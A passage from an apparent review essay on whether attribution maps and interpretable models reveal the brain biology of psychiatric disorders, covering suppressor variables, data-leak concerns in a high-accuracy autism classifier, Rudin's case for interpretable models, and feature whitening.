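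Clark and colleagues' result matters most for researchers who use maps to look for shortcuts. If a network has learned to recognise patients by a bright band that one hospital's scanner leaves in the image, the map will highlight the band. But the map might highlight it just as strongly if the hospital had scanned equal numbers of patients and controls and the band were useless for telling them apart. In the watermark experiment, the fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 revealed the shortcut far more clearly than any of the maps did. The corresponding test for a psychiatric classifier is to balance patients and controls within each site or hold out whole sites.

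### Repeatability

A map that shows what a network learned about a disorder should also look similar after retraining, unless the retrained network has found a different solution. The largest recent test of this, *Signal or noise?* (2026) from University Medical Center Utrecht, used recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It applied 12 attribution methods to CNNs trained on 873,710 heartbeats from nine diagnostic classes. The CNNs classified the heartbeats very accurately, with AUCs above 0.95.

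Different methods gave maps that correlated weakly with one another. For most methods, maps made by the same method for networks trained from different random starts had average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65. Two maps that correlate at 0.5 share only a quarter of their variation. When the researchers randomised the networks' weights, the maps soon stopped resembling the originals, though those from some methods kept a slight resemblance.

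The study doesn't show whether the methods are noisy or the retrained networks really used different parts of the heartbeat. Either would be a problem for someone who wants to learn about a disease from a single network. Psychiatric classifiers have weaker signals and often less than a hundredth of the data, so their maps are likely to be less stable. Heart recordings differ from brain scans in too many ways to say how much less stable.

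Agreement between networks' attribution maps is only partly reassuring. In *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of autism, SmoothGrad maps for four types of network all highlighted structural features of the ventricles and functional features of the temporal cortex. But the networks were trained on the same dataset, so they could share a confound, and a bias in SmoothGrad would affect all four maps.

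### Training networks to give clearer maps

Some of the instability comes from the networks. A gradient map becomes erratic if tiny changes to the scan alter the prediction abruptly. SmoothGrad averages over such changes after training, but researchers can also train the network to be less sensitive to them. In adversarial training, a program computes the small change to each training scan that would most worsen the prediction, adds it to the scan, and trains the network to predict correctly despite it.

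McClure and colleagues tried this on fMRI from 965 volunteers in the Human Connectome Project, a large study of healthy adults. They trained CNNs to identify which of seven tasks, such as a language or a gambling task, had produced a map of brain activity. As an approximate correct answer, they took each person's activity during one task and subtracted that person's average over all seven, leaving the activity that distinguishes the task from the others.

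Adversarial training barely changed accuracy (98.1 percent with it, 98.4 percent without), but the gradient maps matched the correct answer significantly better. They also matched it better than SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient maps from the ordinary network. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how informative their maps are, and a researcher could choose the one with the better maps while losing little accuracy.

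The comparison measures whether a map shows where brain activity differs between tasks, but a network need not use all of those differences. An ordinary network that relied on only a few would score low even if its map showed exactly what it used. Adversarial training may have improved the scores partly by making the network use more of the available activity. That would still be useful, provided researchers report the accuracy and the map of the same network. Identifying a task is also much easier than diagnosing a disorder, and a network that barely detects depression may lose that slight accuracy when it is also trained to resist alterations to the scan.

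### What a psychiatric map would need

The tests with a known answer used anatomy, white matter spots, age, tasks done in the scanner, or cats and dogs as the target, and none used a psychiatric diagnosis. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can mark where depression is in the brain and compare a map with it. Rahman's test included schizophrenia and autism, but it measured whether the highlighted data were informative, which is a weaker standard than matching a known answer.

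Good results for SmoothGrad may not carry over to psychiatric diagnoses. Siegel and colleagues' weakest network, the one for the insula, explained 27 percent of the variance in its target after training on about 36,600 people, and SmoothGrad still found the insula 99 percent of the time. The best scan-based classifier of depression in the study by Winter and colleagues, which had 1,801 people in total, explained about 5 percent of the variance in the diagnosis. The signal for depression, if there is one, may also be spread over many regions rather than concentrated in one. Siegel and colleagues tested only CNNs on structural scans, not transformers or fMRI.

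Researchers could narrow this gap with a control experiment. They would train the same kind of network on the same scans to predict an invented diagnosis, such as having a hippocampus that is unusually small for the person's brain, and compute maps by the method they intend to use. To imitate a disorder with weak effects on the brain, they could flip some of the labels at random. If a network can recognise a small hippocampus with 80 percent accuracy, flipping 30 percent of the labels lowers its measured accuracy to 62 percent at best. If the method cannot find the hippocampus, its map of depression deserves little confidence. If it can, the map is more credible, though a real disorder may be harder to locate than a single structure.

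The map of the real classifier should change when the researcher randomizes the network's weights and when the researcher retrains it on shuffled diagnoses. Its main regions should reappear after retraining from several random starts. The researcher should then alter the highlighted regions, for instance by replacing them with the same regions from a control's scan, and see whether the prediction changes. Altering unhighlighted regions of the same size would show whether the highlighted ones matter more to the prediction. These checks are worth doing only for a classifier that works at new sites, because a map can accurately show what a classifier used even if the classifier relied on differences between scanners.

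Such comparisons remain rare for psychiatric data. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* reports a search of studies published between 2010 and mid-2025 that returned 2,847 results but found no systematic framework for deciding which interpretability methods work best on functional connectivity. For anatomy, the University of Tübingen's 2026–2028 project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* aims to extend tests with localised anatomical targets to more network designs and to clinically relevant patterns.

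## Why what the model used may not be the biology of the disorder

An attribution map that passes every test in the previous section shows what a classifier used, but a psychiatrist usually wants to know how patients' brains differ. Premise 4 links the two by assuming that whatever the classifier used is itself associated with the diagnosis. This can be false even when the classifier is excellent and the map is perfectly faithful.

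### A region that helps without being affected

Suppose researchers measure activity in two brain regions. The first measurement is *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, where *s* is a signal that the disorder raises and *d* is noise, perhaps from breathing, which changes blood oxygen throughout the brain. The disorder does not affect the second region, so its measurement is only the noise, *x*₂ = *d*. On average, *s* is one unit higher in patients than in controls. Within each group, *s* has a standard deviation of 1 and *d* has a standard deviation of 2.

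The first region alone gives a standardised difference of 1/√5, or 0.45, and 59 percent accuracy. The second alone gives 50 percent, which is chance. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*, so subtracting the second measurement from the first removes the noise and raises accuracy to 69 percent. The best classifier therefore has weights of 1 and −1. A gradient map would show the two regions as equally important, although the second is the same in patients and controls.

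The second region is a suppressor. It helps because it shows how much of a high value in the first region is noise. If two people both have *x*₁ = 3, but *x*₂ is 3 in one and 0 in the other, only the person with *x*₂ = 0 has any disease signal.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured one. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

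Unlike a confound, a suppressor is not associated with the diagnosis in the study's sample. Clark and colleagues note that using a suppressor often improves a model's predictions. Attribution maps display confounds and suppressors in the same way.

Deleting features to test a map does not reveal the suppressor either. Without *x*₂, the classifier in the example can no longer cancel the noise, so its error grows and the test ranks *x*₂ as important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature problem. Gradients, deletion and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between people, all assign importance to the suppressor whenever its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative feature.

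### From weights to patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear classifiers. A weight describes how to combine a measurement with the others. They replaced it with a pattern, which describes how the measurement varies with the classifier's output *ŝ*. For a single output, the pattern is

*a* = Cov(*x*) *w* / Var(*ŝ*),

where *w* is the list of weights and Cov(*x*) is the table of variances and covariances of the measurements. Multiplying this table by the weights gives the covariance of each measurement with the output. In the example, *ŝ* = *s*, and *s* and *d* are independent, so

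Cov(*x*₁, *ŝ*) = Var(*s*) and Cov(*x*₂, *ŝ*) = Cov(*d*, *s*) = 0.

Dividing both by Var(*s*) gives the pattern (1, 0), so only the first region remains important. Researchers still use this correction. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to the connections between 400 brain regions, and *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* also uses it.

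Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the idea into a general requirement that a method mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically dependent on the target, meaning that its distribution differs between patients and controls. To test methods against this requirement, they generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the class signal in the two left-hand corners and a distractor, unrelated to the class, in the two upper corners. The upper right corner contained only the distractor and was therefore a pure suppressor. LIME, permutation importance and two versions of LRP all assigned importance to it. Permutation importance and at least one version of LRP gave it much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal. Haufe's patterns recovered the signal almost perfectly when it was strong.

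According to *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)*, which describes software for analysing brain recordings, the corrected patterns are equivalent to the plain difference between the two classes. In linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, the weights are the difference between the group averages multiplied by the inverse of Cov(*x*). Multiplying by Cov(*x*) undoes the inverse and leaves the difference between the averages. Researchers have computed this kind of group comparison voxel by voxel since the 1990s. The classifier shows how well the differences work together for prediction, but it adds nothing to the map of where they are.

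The correction does not remove confounds either. If a classifier recognises patients by their scanner, its output covaries with everything the scanner changes, and the corrected map highlights all of it. The map also highlights regions the classifier ignored. If amygdala volume rises and falls with hippocampal volume, the map for a classifier that uses only the hippocampus will still include the amygdala.

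### Patterns in networks that are not linear

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (*XAI-TRIS*, 2023) tested whether suppressors also mislead explanations of more complicated models. For each problem, they hid small block shapes in 40,000 images and trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a CNN to tell the shapes apart. In some versions they blurred the background noise, so that pixels next to a shape shared noise with pixels inside it and became suppressors. Most of the 16 attribution methods did worse on these versions, and a simple edge filter often matched or beat them. Two methods that extend Haufe's idea to deep networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, did well on the linear problem but poorly when the shapes could move around the image. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different maps.

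Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, correct the explanation separately for each person. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network near that person's data with a weighted sum of its features, as LIME does. It then replaces the weights with the covariance between each feature and the weighted sum, calculated mainly from training examples similar to that person's data.

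They illustrate it with three measurements, *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*. In one class of people, the signals *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs. The best classifier checks the sign of (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃), which equals *s*₁*s*₂. For a person with *s*₁ = 2 and *s*₂ = 1, the gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor *x*₃ appears as important as *x*₁. PatternLocal gives (1, 2, 0), which assigns no importance to *x*₃.

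The cancellation depends on a wide neighbourhood. Among scans that barely differ, the shared noise hardly shows, the covariances become uninformative, and the corrected explanation moves back towards the gradient. But a wide neighbourhood makes the weighted sum a poorer approximation of the network. PatternLocal also needs many training examples near each person, and psychiatric studies often have only a few hundred in total. It did better than the other attribution methods on the nonlinear problems in XAI-TRIS, but the edge filters were as good or better for moving shapes on a blurred background. In the published examples of MRI slices with artificial lesions, its maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did. Gjølbye and colleagues still advise treating such maps as "suggestive rather than definitive".

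The same example shows a weakness in the requirement that an important feature must depend on the target. *s*₁ and *s*₂ each have the same distribution in both classes, and only the relation between them matters. *x*₁ and *x*₂ would fail the requirement, along with the suppressor, if they were judged one at a time. In a psychiatric disorder, two regions could likewise be active together in patients and in opposition in controls, while each region alone looked normal. A functional connectivity table would give that relation as a single number, which would differ between the groups and meet the requirement. Whether a feature counts as important therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the brain.

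### Whether the suppressor belongs in the explanation

One can object that leaving a suppressor out of an explanation makes it unfaithful, because the model uses the suppressor. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that both *x*₁ and *x*₂ influence the model's decision, but note that only *x*₁ is related to the target. They argue that readers take a brain map to be about the disease, so the map should highlight only features related to the target.

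A hospital deciding whether to use the classifier needs the first kind of explanation. Suppose a new hospital's scanner measures the two regions with different coils, so they no longer share noise. The classifier then subtracts unrelated noise, and its accuracy falls from 69 to 57 percent, below the 59 percent achievable with *x*₁ alone. A map that left out *x*₂ would hide the cause of this drop.

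Researchers can report both the uncorrected map, which describes the model, and the pattern, which describes what varies with the model's output. They can also check premise 4 more directly by measuring a feature, either a brain region or a unit inside the network, in people who were not in the training data and testing whether it differs between patients and controls. Making the features uncorrelated before the classifier uses them would avoid linear suppressors altogether, because weights and patterns then agree. One of the designs in the next section does something similar inside a network.

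### Matching the map to the literature

Premise 5 is that a feature that differs between patients and controls also reflects the biology of the disorder. The usual evidence for this is a paragraph stating that earlier studies have linked the same regions to the same disorder.

A match between the regions a network used and those already linked to a disorder is weak evidence that the network learned the disorder's biology, because such a match is easy to get by chance. The 2025 autism study *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* lists regions that earlier work had already linked to autism: the frontal cortex, the temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, the primary sensory cortex and two large networks. The first four make up more than half of the 116 regions in the study's atlas. If a broken method picked ten regions at random, about five would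 match the literature, and the chance of no match would be below one in a thousand.

A match with the literature supports a finding only to the extent that true findings match more often than false ones. Suppose a genuine biological feature would match something in the literature 95 percent of the time, and an artefact 90 percent of the time. A reader who thought a feature had a 50 percent chance of being genuine should raise that to about 51 percent after learning of the match.

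Matching a network's features to the literature also works against the purpose of training it on whole scans, which was to find something nobody had thought to measure. The literature can confirm only features it already contains, and those are not discoveries. Earlier findings can support a new one when researchers state in advance which region should differ, in which direction and by how much, because such a prediction could fail.

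### An autism classifier with 98 percent accuracy

The autism study reports 98.2 percent accuracy and identifies visual areas at the back of the brain, the calcarine sulcus and the cuneus, as critical for recognising autism. It used resting fMRI from 408 autistic people and 476 controls at 17 sites, all from the public ABIDE I collection. The researchers computed 6,670 connections between brain regions for each person and kept the 1,000 most useful for the diagnosis. A network then compressed these to 100 numbers and classified the person. The researchers tested it by five-fold cross-validation.

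Few results in the field come close to this accuracy. The best entries in the autism competition reached the equivalent of about 72 percent on hidden data and about 66 percent on a separate European sample. In the BRAINMARKS benchmark, the best autism score was 62 percent. According to the study, deep networks given all the connections directly had peaked at 66.8 percent. Expert clinicians agree with one another about 95 percent of the time, so this classifier would match the recorded diagnoses more often than a second clinician would.

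The most likely weak point is the step in which the researchers used the diagnoses to select the 1,000 connections. The paper describes this step before the cross-validation and does not state that they repeated it inside each training fold. If they used all 884 people to select the connections, the result has the selection leak described in the first section.

The inflation could be large. Suppose the 6,670 connections were independent random noise, and the researchers kept the 1,000 with the largest group differences in the whole sample. A simple classifier that adds up these connections, weighted by the group differences in the training folds, would reach about 93 percent accuracy in cross-validation. Real connections are correlated, which would change this figure. The study's selection method looks for connections that work well together, which could increase the figure.

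This does not prove that a leak occurred. But the survey *Role of Artificial Intelligence for Autism Diagnosis Using DTI and fMRI* reports that an earlier study combining the same selection method with the same type of network also reached 93.59 percent on ABIDE data, while a CNN without the selection step reached 70.5 percent. The researchers could easily test for a leak by shuffling the diagnoses and rerunning everything, including the selection. If accuracy stayed far above 50 percent, the procedure itself would be inflating it. Differences between sites can't account for the result, since guessing each person's diagnosis from the site alone would be right only 56 percent of the time.

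The study offers reasons to believe that the visual regions are involved in the disorder. The same regions recurred when the researchers processed the scans with three different pipelines, but all three pipelines started from the same people, so a chance difference in this sample would tend to recur in each. Accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the connections that integrated gradients ranked highest and retrained the network, but removing connections that carried leaked information would have the same effect.

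The third reason is an unusually specific match with independent research. An earlier study of gene activity across the cortex had found the largest abnormalities in the primary visual cortex, the same area that ranked highest in all three pipelines. That is better evidence than a match with a region as broad as the frontal cortex, but nothing in the imaging study connects gene activity to the correlations between regions in a resting volunteer. Visual connectivity also changes when people close their eyes or grow drowsy, so a difference in how the two groups rested could produce the same map. The imaging study does not establish whether the visual connections are stronger or weaker in autism, so a difference in either direction would count as a match. The researchers call for tests on other datasets, and until someone runs them, the role of the visual regions remains a hypothesis.

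### Why there is no answer key

A surgeon can send a suspected tumour to a pathologist to check what a scan seemed to show. Psychiatry has no lesion to outline and no tissue test, so when an explanation of a network's prediction points to the wrong brain region, no such check can reveal the error.

The differences are also small. A study published in July 2026 compared brain age gaps (predicted minus actual age) across disorders, using structural scans from 45,900 healthy people and 2,698 patients. The accuracies in the table are calculated from Cohen's *d* as shown in the first section.

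| Condition | Brain age gap, patients against controls (*d*) | Best accuracy from the gap alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.97 | 69% |
| Tobacco use disorder | 0.72 | 64% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.53 | 60% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.46 | 59% |
| Depression | 0.28 | 56% |
| Autism | 0.06 | 51% |
| ADHD | 0.01 | 50% |

The values for autism and ADHD are indistinguishable from zero. The gap is larger for tobacco use disorder than for schizophrenia, and many people with schizophrenia smoke. The comparison did not account for the overlap between addiction and psychiatric illness, so part of the gap in schizophrenia may be due to smoking. Small effects also take large samples to check. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.28, an independent study needs about 200 people in each group. For a *d* of 0.06, it needs more than 4,000.

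A single diagnosis may also cover several conditions. The DSM's rule for major depression allows 227 combinations of symptoms, so two patients can share just one symptom. Gray (2026) reports genetic evidence of this variety in *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens*. Geneticists compared 106,684 people whose depression began in adolescence or early adulthood with 451,042 people without depression. They highlighted 56 genes, 38 of which showed evidence of differing from the genetic findings for depression across the lifespan. If half of a study's patients have a brain change of *d* = 0.6 and the others have none, the group average is about 0.3. If the two halves have equal changes in opposite directions, the average difference disappears. A network might still learn both changes, but a map averaged across patients would describe neither group.

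Conversely, different diagnoses may share the same brain features. Dockrill (2026), in *Five Different Psychiatric Disorders Share One Hidden Brain Glitch, Scans Reveal*, describes a resting fMRI study of 1,691 controls and 1,620 patients with ADHD, autism, bipolar disorder, depression or schizophrenia. The researchers measured how grey and white matter jointly carry information. One spatial pattern accounted for about 34 percent of the variation in abnormalities across the five conditions, and it stayed largely the same when the researchers left out any one condition.

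A network trained to tell depressed people from healthy ones could learn this shared pattern, which is real but not specific to depression. Medication and head movement also occur across diagnoses and could contribute to a common pattern. The researchers linked the pattern to gene activity, especially in astrocytes, cells that support neurons. But this link does not single out astrocytes as a cause, because the pattern runs along an axis from sensory and motor areas to those for complex thought, and many properties of the cortex vary along that axis.

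Even a specific feature may be a result of the illness rather than a cause. Psychologists have long suspected that attending to negative information makes people vulnerable to depression. *Early depressive symptoms forecast changes in visual attention among at-risk youth* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that followed children over time. Growing depressive symptoms predicted later changes in how the children looked at emotional faces, depending on whether depression ran in the family, but changes in gaze did not predict later symptoms. Measuring the children only once would have shown the association but not its direction. Most psychiatric classifiers have the same limitation because they learn from one scan per person.

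### Evidence that could confirm a learned feature

No single result can stand in for the missing answer key, but several kinds of evidence each exclude a rival explanation.

| Evidence | What it argues against | What could still explain the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The feature differs between new patients and controls | A suppressor | A confound |
| The difference recurs at new hospitals | A scanner effect | Medication or movement |
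| Patients with other diagnoses lack it | A general effect of mental illness | A consequence of this illness |
| It predicts illness in people without symptoms | A consequence of illness or treatment | An earlier cause of both, such as hardship |
| Genetic variants that alter it also alter the risk | A consequence of illness | Variants with two separate effects |
| Altering it in a randomised trial alters symptoms | A mere by-product | A treatment that also acts elsewhere |

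The most relevant recent attempt is a study of adolescents published in *Science Advances* in August 2026. According to *Machine learning uncovers early warning signs of depression in brain scans* (Petrova, 2026), Han Lu and Qiang Luo began with the hypothesis that the visual cortex distorts signs of social threat in people prone to depression. They analysed fMRI from 1,332 nineteen-year-olds and built a deep network that simulates how the brain learns to recognise emotional expressions. From it they derived a marker of how much a person's perception of angry faces depends on prior expectations rather than the face itself. Unlike an activation in an ordinary classifier, this marker has a stated meaning, so other researchers can test it by other means.

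Du (2026), in *Chinese scientists develop ‘brain-reading’ AI model to help predict depression risk*, adds that the marker at age 19 predicted depressive symptoms at 23, even after accounting for family stress and socioeconomic factors. Data from an independent group of people with depression supported the result. The marker was also linked to a genetic variant associated with depression and to polygenic risk, a score that adds up the small effects of many variants. Lu cautions that the findings still need testing in older adults and other ethnic groups.

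Prediction over four years is better evidence than a comparison of patients with controls, because symptoms at 23 cannot have altered a scan at 19, though symptoms already present at 19 could have. Someone mildly depressed at 19 is more likely to be depressed at 23, and Dolan's report shows that symptoms can come before a change in how young people look at faces. The strictest test would include only participants who had no symptoms at 19. The independent group helps establish that the marker accompanies depression, but its patients were already ill, so it can't show that the marker comes first. Replicating the prediction would require a second group of healthy adolescents and several years of follow-up.

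Independent cohorts are most useful when they differ in the things that might have biased the first study's results. The Keck School of Medicine's *Global team launches largest-ever study of brain function across eight mental illnesses* (October 2026) announced a five-year project to analyse more than 94,000 scans from 27 countries with one shared method. Comparing eight disorders should reveal which features are specific to a diagnosis. But a shared method can introduce the same errors in every country, and patients in all of them may take similar drugs.

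Agreement between sites needs this kind of check even when it looks impressive. *A novel approach for ASD recognition based on graph attention networks* lists the brain regions that a classifier selected for autism at five separate sites. The lists differ considerably, but four of them include every region numbered from 40 to 47 in an atlas of about 200 regions. The study suggests that such recurring regions matter for autism whatever the site. But eight consecutive numbers could also result from the order of the atlas list, as in the ADHD map. Shuffling the atlas numbering and retraining would show which explanation is right.

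Genetic evidence is useful because a person's inherited variants are fixed at conception, so neither an illness nor its treatment can change them. The adolescent-depression study in Gray's report used genetic analyses as evidence that earlier puberty may contribute to depression. If variants that bring puberty forward are also associated with depression, depression cannot have caused those variants. Researchers could apply the same logic to a learned feature by running the trained network on tens of thousands of scans from a general population and looking for variants that influence the feature. The association Lu's team reported is a first step, but people at higher genetic risk also have more symptoms, which could have changed the marker. The association would be more convincing if it held among people who had never been depressed.

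Experiments give the strongest evidence about whether a feature the model used contributes to the symptoms, because researchers decide who receives the intervention. They could randomly assign patients to real or sham transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in the cortex near the skull. If real stimulation moved the feature towards the average for people without the disorder, and symptoms improved most in the patients whose feature moved most, the feature would probably be a step in the process that produces the symptoms. The illness might still have begun elsewhere. Similarly, blocking the nerve from a decayed tooth relieves the pain because the nerve carries the pain signals, but the decay causes those signals.

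Stimulation also needs a target in the brain, such as a patch of frontal cortex. Before an activation inside a network can help clinicians choose a target, someone must work out which property of the brain it measures.

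## Models built to be interpretable

One way to avoid that work is to build a classifier from quantities that already have names, such as the volumes of known brain regions. If the model multiplies each volume by a weight and adds up the results, readers can see what it uses without a map. Premise 3, that the explanation shows what the model used, then holds automatically, because the weighted sum is both the model and its explanation.

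### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In Rudin's terms, a black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that makes it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the field.

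Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, though many researchers assume it must be. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy much more by using interpretable results to find and correct errors in the data.

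Rudin then argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that reproduced the calculation exactly could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 percent of people, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell who they are. It may also reach the same predictions from different features. For instance, a rule based on race can mimic a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, because race correlates with both.

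This objection applies best to methods like LIME, which fit a second model to approximate the first. A gradient comes from the network itself, and SmoothGrad's results in Siegel and colleagues' tests show that a map can identify the region a network uses without reproducing the whole calculation. But Rudin also objects that maps show where the network's information came from, not how the network used it. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

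Rudin also argues that a doctor who knows something the model doesn't, such as a recent change of medication, can't judge how far to adjust a black box's output. She adds that complicated models make data-entry mistakes more likely. A risk score used in American courts needs more than 130 entries, so if 1 percent of entries were wrong, about 73 percent of forms would contain at least one mistake.

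Rudin therefore proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, describes a stricter version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts this would rule out black boxes almost entirely. Rudin also offers a milder rule that would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even this would improve psychiatric imaging, where papers often present new networks without a simple baseline.

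### The objection from raw scans

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to data with meaningful features, and a raw scan has none, since the brightness of a single voxel means little by itself. A weighted sum of 884,736 voxels is mathematically simple, but no one could interpret it. Limiting the sum to ten voxels wouldn't help, because the choice among neighbouring voxels with nearly the same brightness would be arbitrary.

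Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, where deep learning brings its largest gains, but argues that designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. With brain scans, researchers can also use standard software to measure the volume and thickness of named brain regions before modeling. The model then can't use anything the software doesn't measure, and capturing that information was the reason for using deep networks.

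Rudin argues that an interpretable model might also find the hidden patterns credited to black boxes, if those patterns matter enough to improve predictions. But a researcher would have to design a model that can represent the right kind of pattern, which is difficult when nobody knows what a disorder looks like in the brain.

### Linear models on named regions

A logistic regression on regional brain volumes is among the most transparent designs because a reader can inspect every weight and recompute any prediction by hand. The weights are still hard to interpret when the volumes of different regions are correlated, as those of the left and right hippocampus are, because many combinations of weights then give nearly the same predictions.

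Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, tried to separate such pairs before training. Whitening replaces two correlated measures with two uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. If *R* is the pair's table of correlations, with principal directions *U* and variances *Λ* along them, the whitening matrix is

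*W* = *U* *Λ*^(−1/2) *U*ᵀ.

If the left and right volumes, measured in standard deviations, correlate at 0.8, the new left measure is 1.49 × left − 0.75 × right, and the new right measure is 1.49 × right − 0.75 × left. After training a logistic regression on the new measures, the researchers multiply its weights by *W* to get weights for the original volumes.

They applied this to the left and right versions of each region, and to the grey matter and fluid volumes within each region. For the left and right versions they used a weaker mixture, 0.3*W* + 0.7*I*, where *I* leaves the measures unchanged, because the link between the two sides might differ in patients. The data included 280 measures per person from 861 people at 12 sites, 44 percent of them with bipolar disorder, and 604 people at 4 sites, 46 percent of them with schizophrenia.

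| Task | AUC, plain | AUC, whitened | Balanced accuracy, plain | Balanced accuracy, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 0.764 | 0.762 | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.817 | 0.810 | 73.8% | 72.4% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the weights changed a great deal. Before whitening, the four largest weights for schizophrenia belonged to the left and right pallidum and putamen. After whitening, only the right pallidum and right putamen remained in the top seven. The number of fluid volumes in the top seven rose from two to five for schizophrenia and from one to five for bipolar disorder, where they now included the third and fourth ventricles.

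These are two different models. Whitening can be undone, so logistic regression without a penalty would give the same weights on the original measures either way. The weights differ because training also penalises large weights, as is usual. Full whitening of a pair that correlates at *r* changes this penalty from *θ*₁² + *θ*₂² to *θ*₁² + *θ*₂² + 2*rθ*₁*θ*₂, where the *θ*s are the weights on those measures. When *r* is positive, this raises the penalty on two weights of the same sign and lowers it on two of opposite sign. A small difference between the left and right pallidum can therefore become a large difference between their weights. The weaker mixture has a smaller effect of the same kind. The two models are equally accurate but rank the regions differently, and we can't tell from their accuracy which ranking is better.

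Petiton and colleagues preferred the whitened weights because they matched ENIGMA's lists of affected regions more closely. The match improved significantly for the cortex in bipolar disorder. For schizophrenia, the overall correlations remained statistically insignificant, which the researchers attribute to differences between atlases. This comparison tests whether the weights are plausible. ENIGMA's lists rank regions by how much each differs between groups, which requires no classifier.

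Some of the new weights are also puzzling. Fluid at the left hippocampus had a weight of −0.159 for schizophrenia. If positive weights point towards illness, extra fluid there counted as evidence of health, although a shrunken hippocampus would leave more fluid around it. Some features may still act as suppressors, because whitening only within pairs leaves correlations between other regions. The right pallidum had the largest weight for both disorders, whichever method the researchers used. Antipsychotic drugs change the volume of structures in this part of the brain, so a weight that is easy to read may still reflect the treatment.

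### Predicting named quantities first

In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network predicts a short list of named quantities from the scan, and a simple model predicts the diagnosis from that list alone. A reader can check each quantity against an independent measurement and see how much it contributes to the predicted diagnosis. A doctor who knows that one of the quantities is wrong can correct it and recompute the result. How the network gets the quantities from the scan remains opaque.

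The closest examples in Munroe and colleagues' review concern Alzheimer's disease. In one study, a recurrent network used data from the first 18 months to forecast seven cognitive scores at month 48, and a simple classifier predicted each person's disease status from those scores, age, sex and education. The resulting explanations covered the scores but not the brain. In another, networks estimated the probability of disease separately for each of 93 regions, and a linear classifier combined the estimates. This showed which regions looked diseased, but not why.

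One interpretable design uses a network to estimate a list of named features from the scan, then a simple model to predict the diagnosis from that list. In psychiatry it is unclear which features to include. If they are regional brain volumes, the design amounts to a linear model of those volumes, with a network replacing the measuring software. Symptoms would mean more to a clinician, but they may be no easier to detect in a scan than the diagnosis. The list can also carry hidden information if researchers train both parts together. For example, estimates of hippocampal volume that run 2 percent high for one hospital would still be good estimates, but they would help the simple model recognise the hospital. Training the network alone on measured volumes, then freezing it, avoids rewarding it for such errors.

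Concept whitening, which Rudin and two colleagues published in 2020 for use on photographs, decorrelates the activations of a layer inside the network and rotates them so that chosen units line up with chosen concepts. Petiton and colleagues know of no neuroimaging study that has adapted it.

### Comparing a scan with typical cases

Prototype models classify people by how closely their scans resemble learned examples, called prototypes. ProtoPNet, which was designed for photographs and has been copied in several brain studies, learns a fixed number of prototypes for each class, each tied to a patch of a training image. It scores how closely any part of a new image matches each prototype and combines the scores into a prediction.

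One autism study in Munroe and colleagues' review trained a transformer on the connectivity tables of 985 people to assign each person to the class of the nearest prototype. A decoder turned the prototypes back into connectivity tables, so the researchers could compare a person with a typical autistic case. For one control participant, the regions that differed most from that case included the right cingulate gyrus and the occipital and frontal poles.

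Prototype models show which typical case a person resembles but not in what respect. They measure similarity as a distance inside the network, and two people may be close because the same scanner produced their images. The patches that ProtoPNet highlights can also be misplaced, because the method assumes that positions inside the network correspond to positions in the image, which is not always true.

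### Showing how a scan would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would reverse the prediction. Rudin's example is a rejected loan applicant who would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. For a brain scan, the change can be shown as an image.

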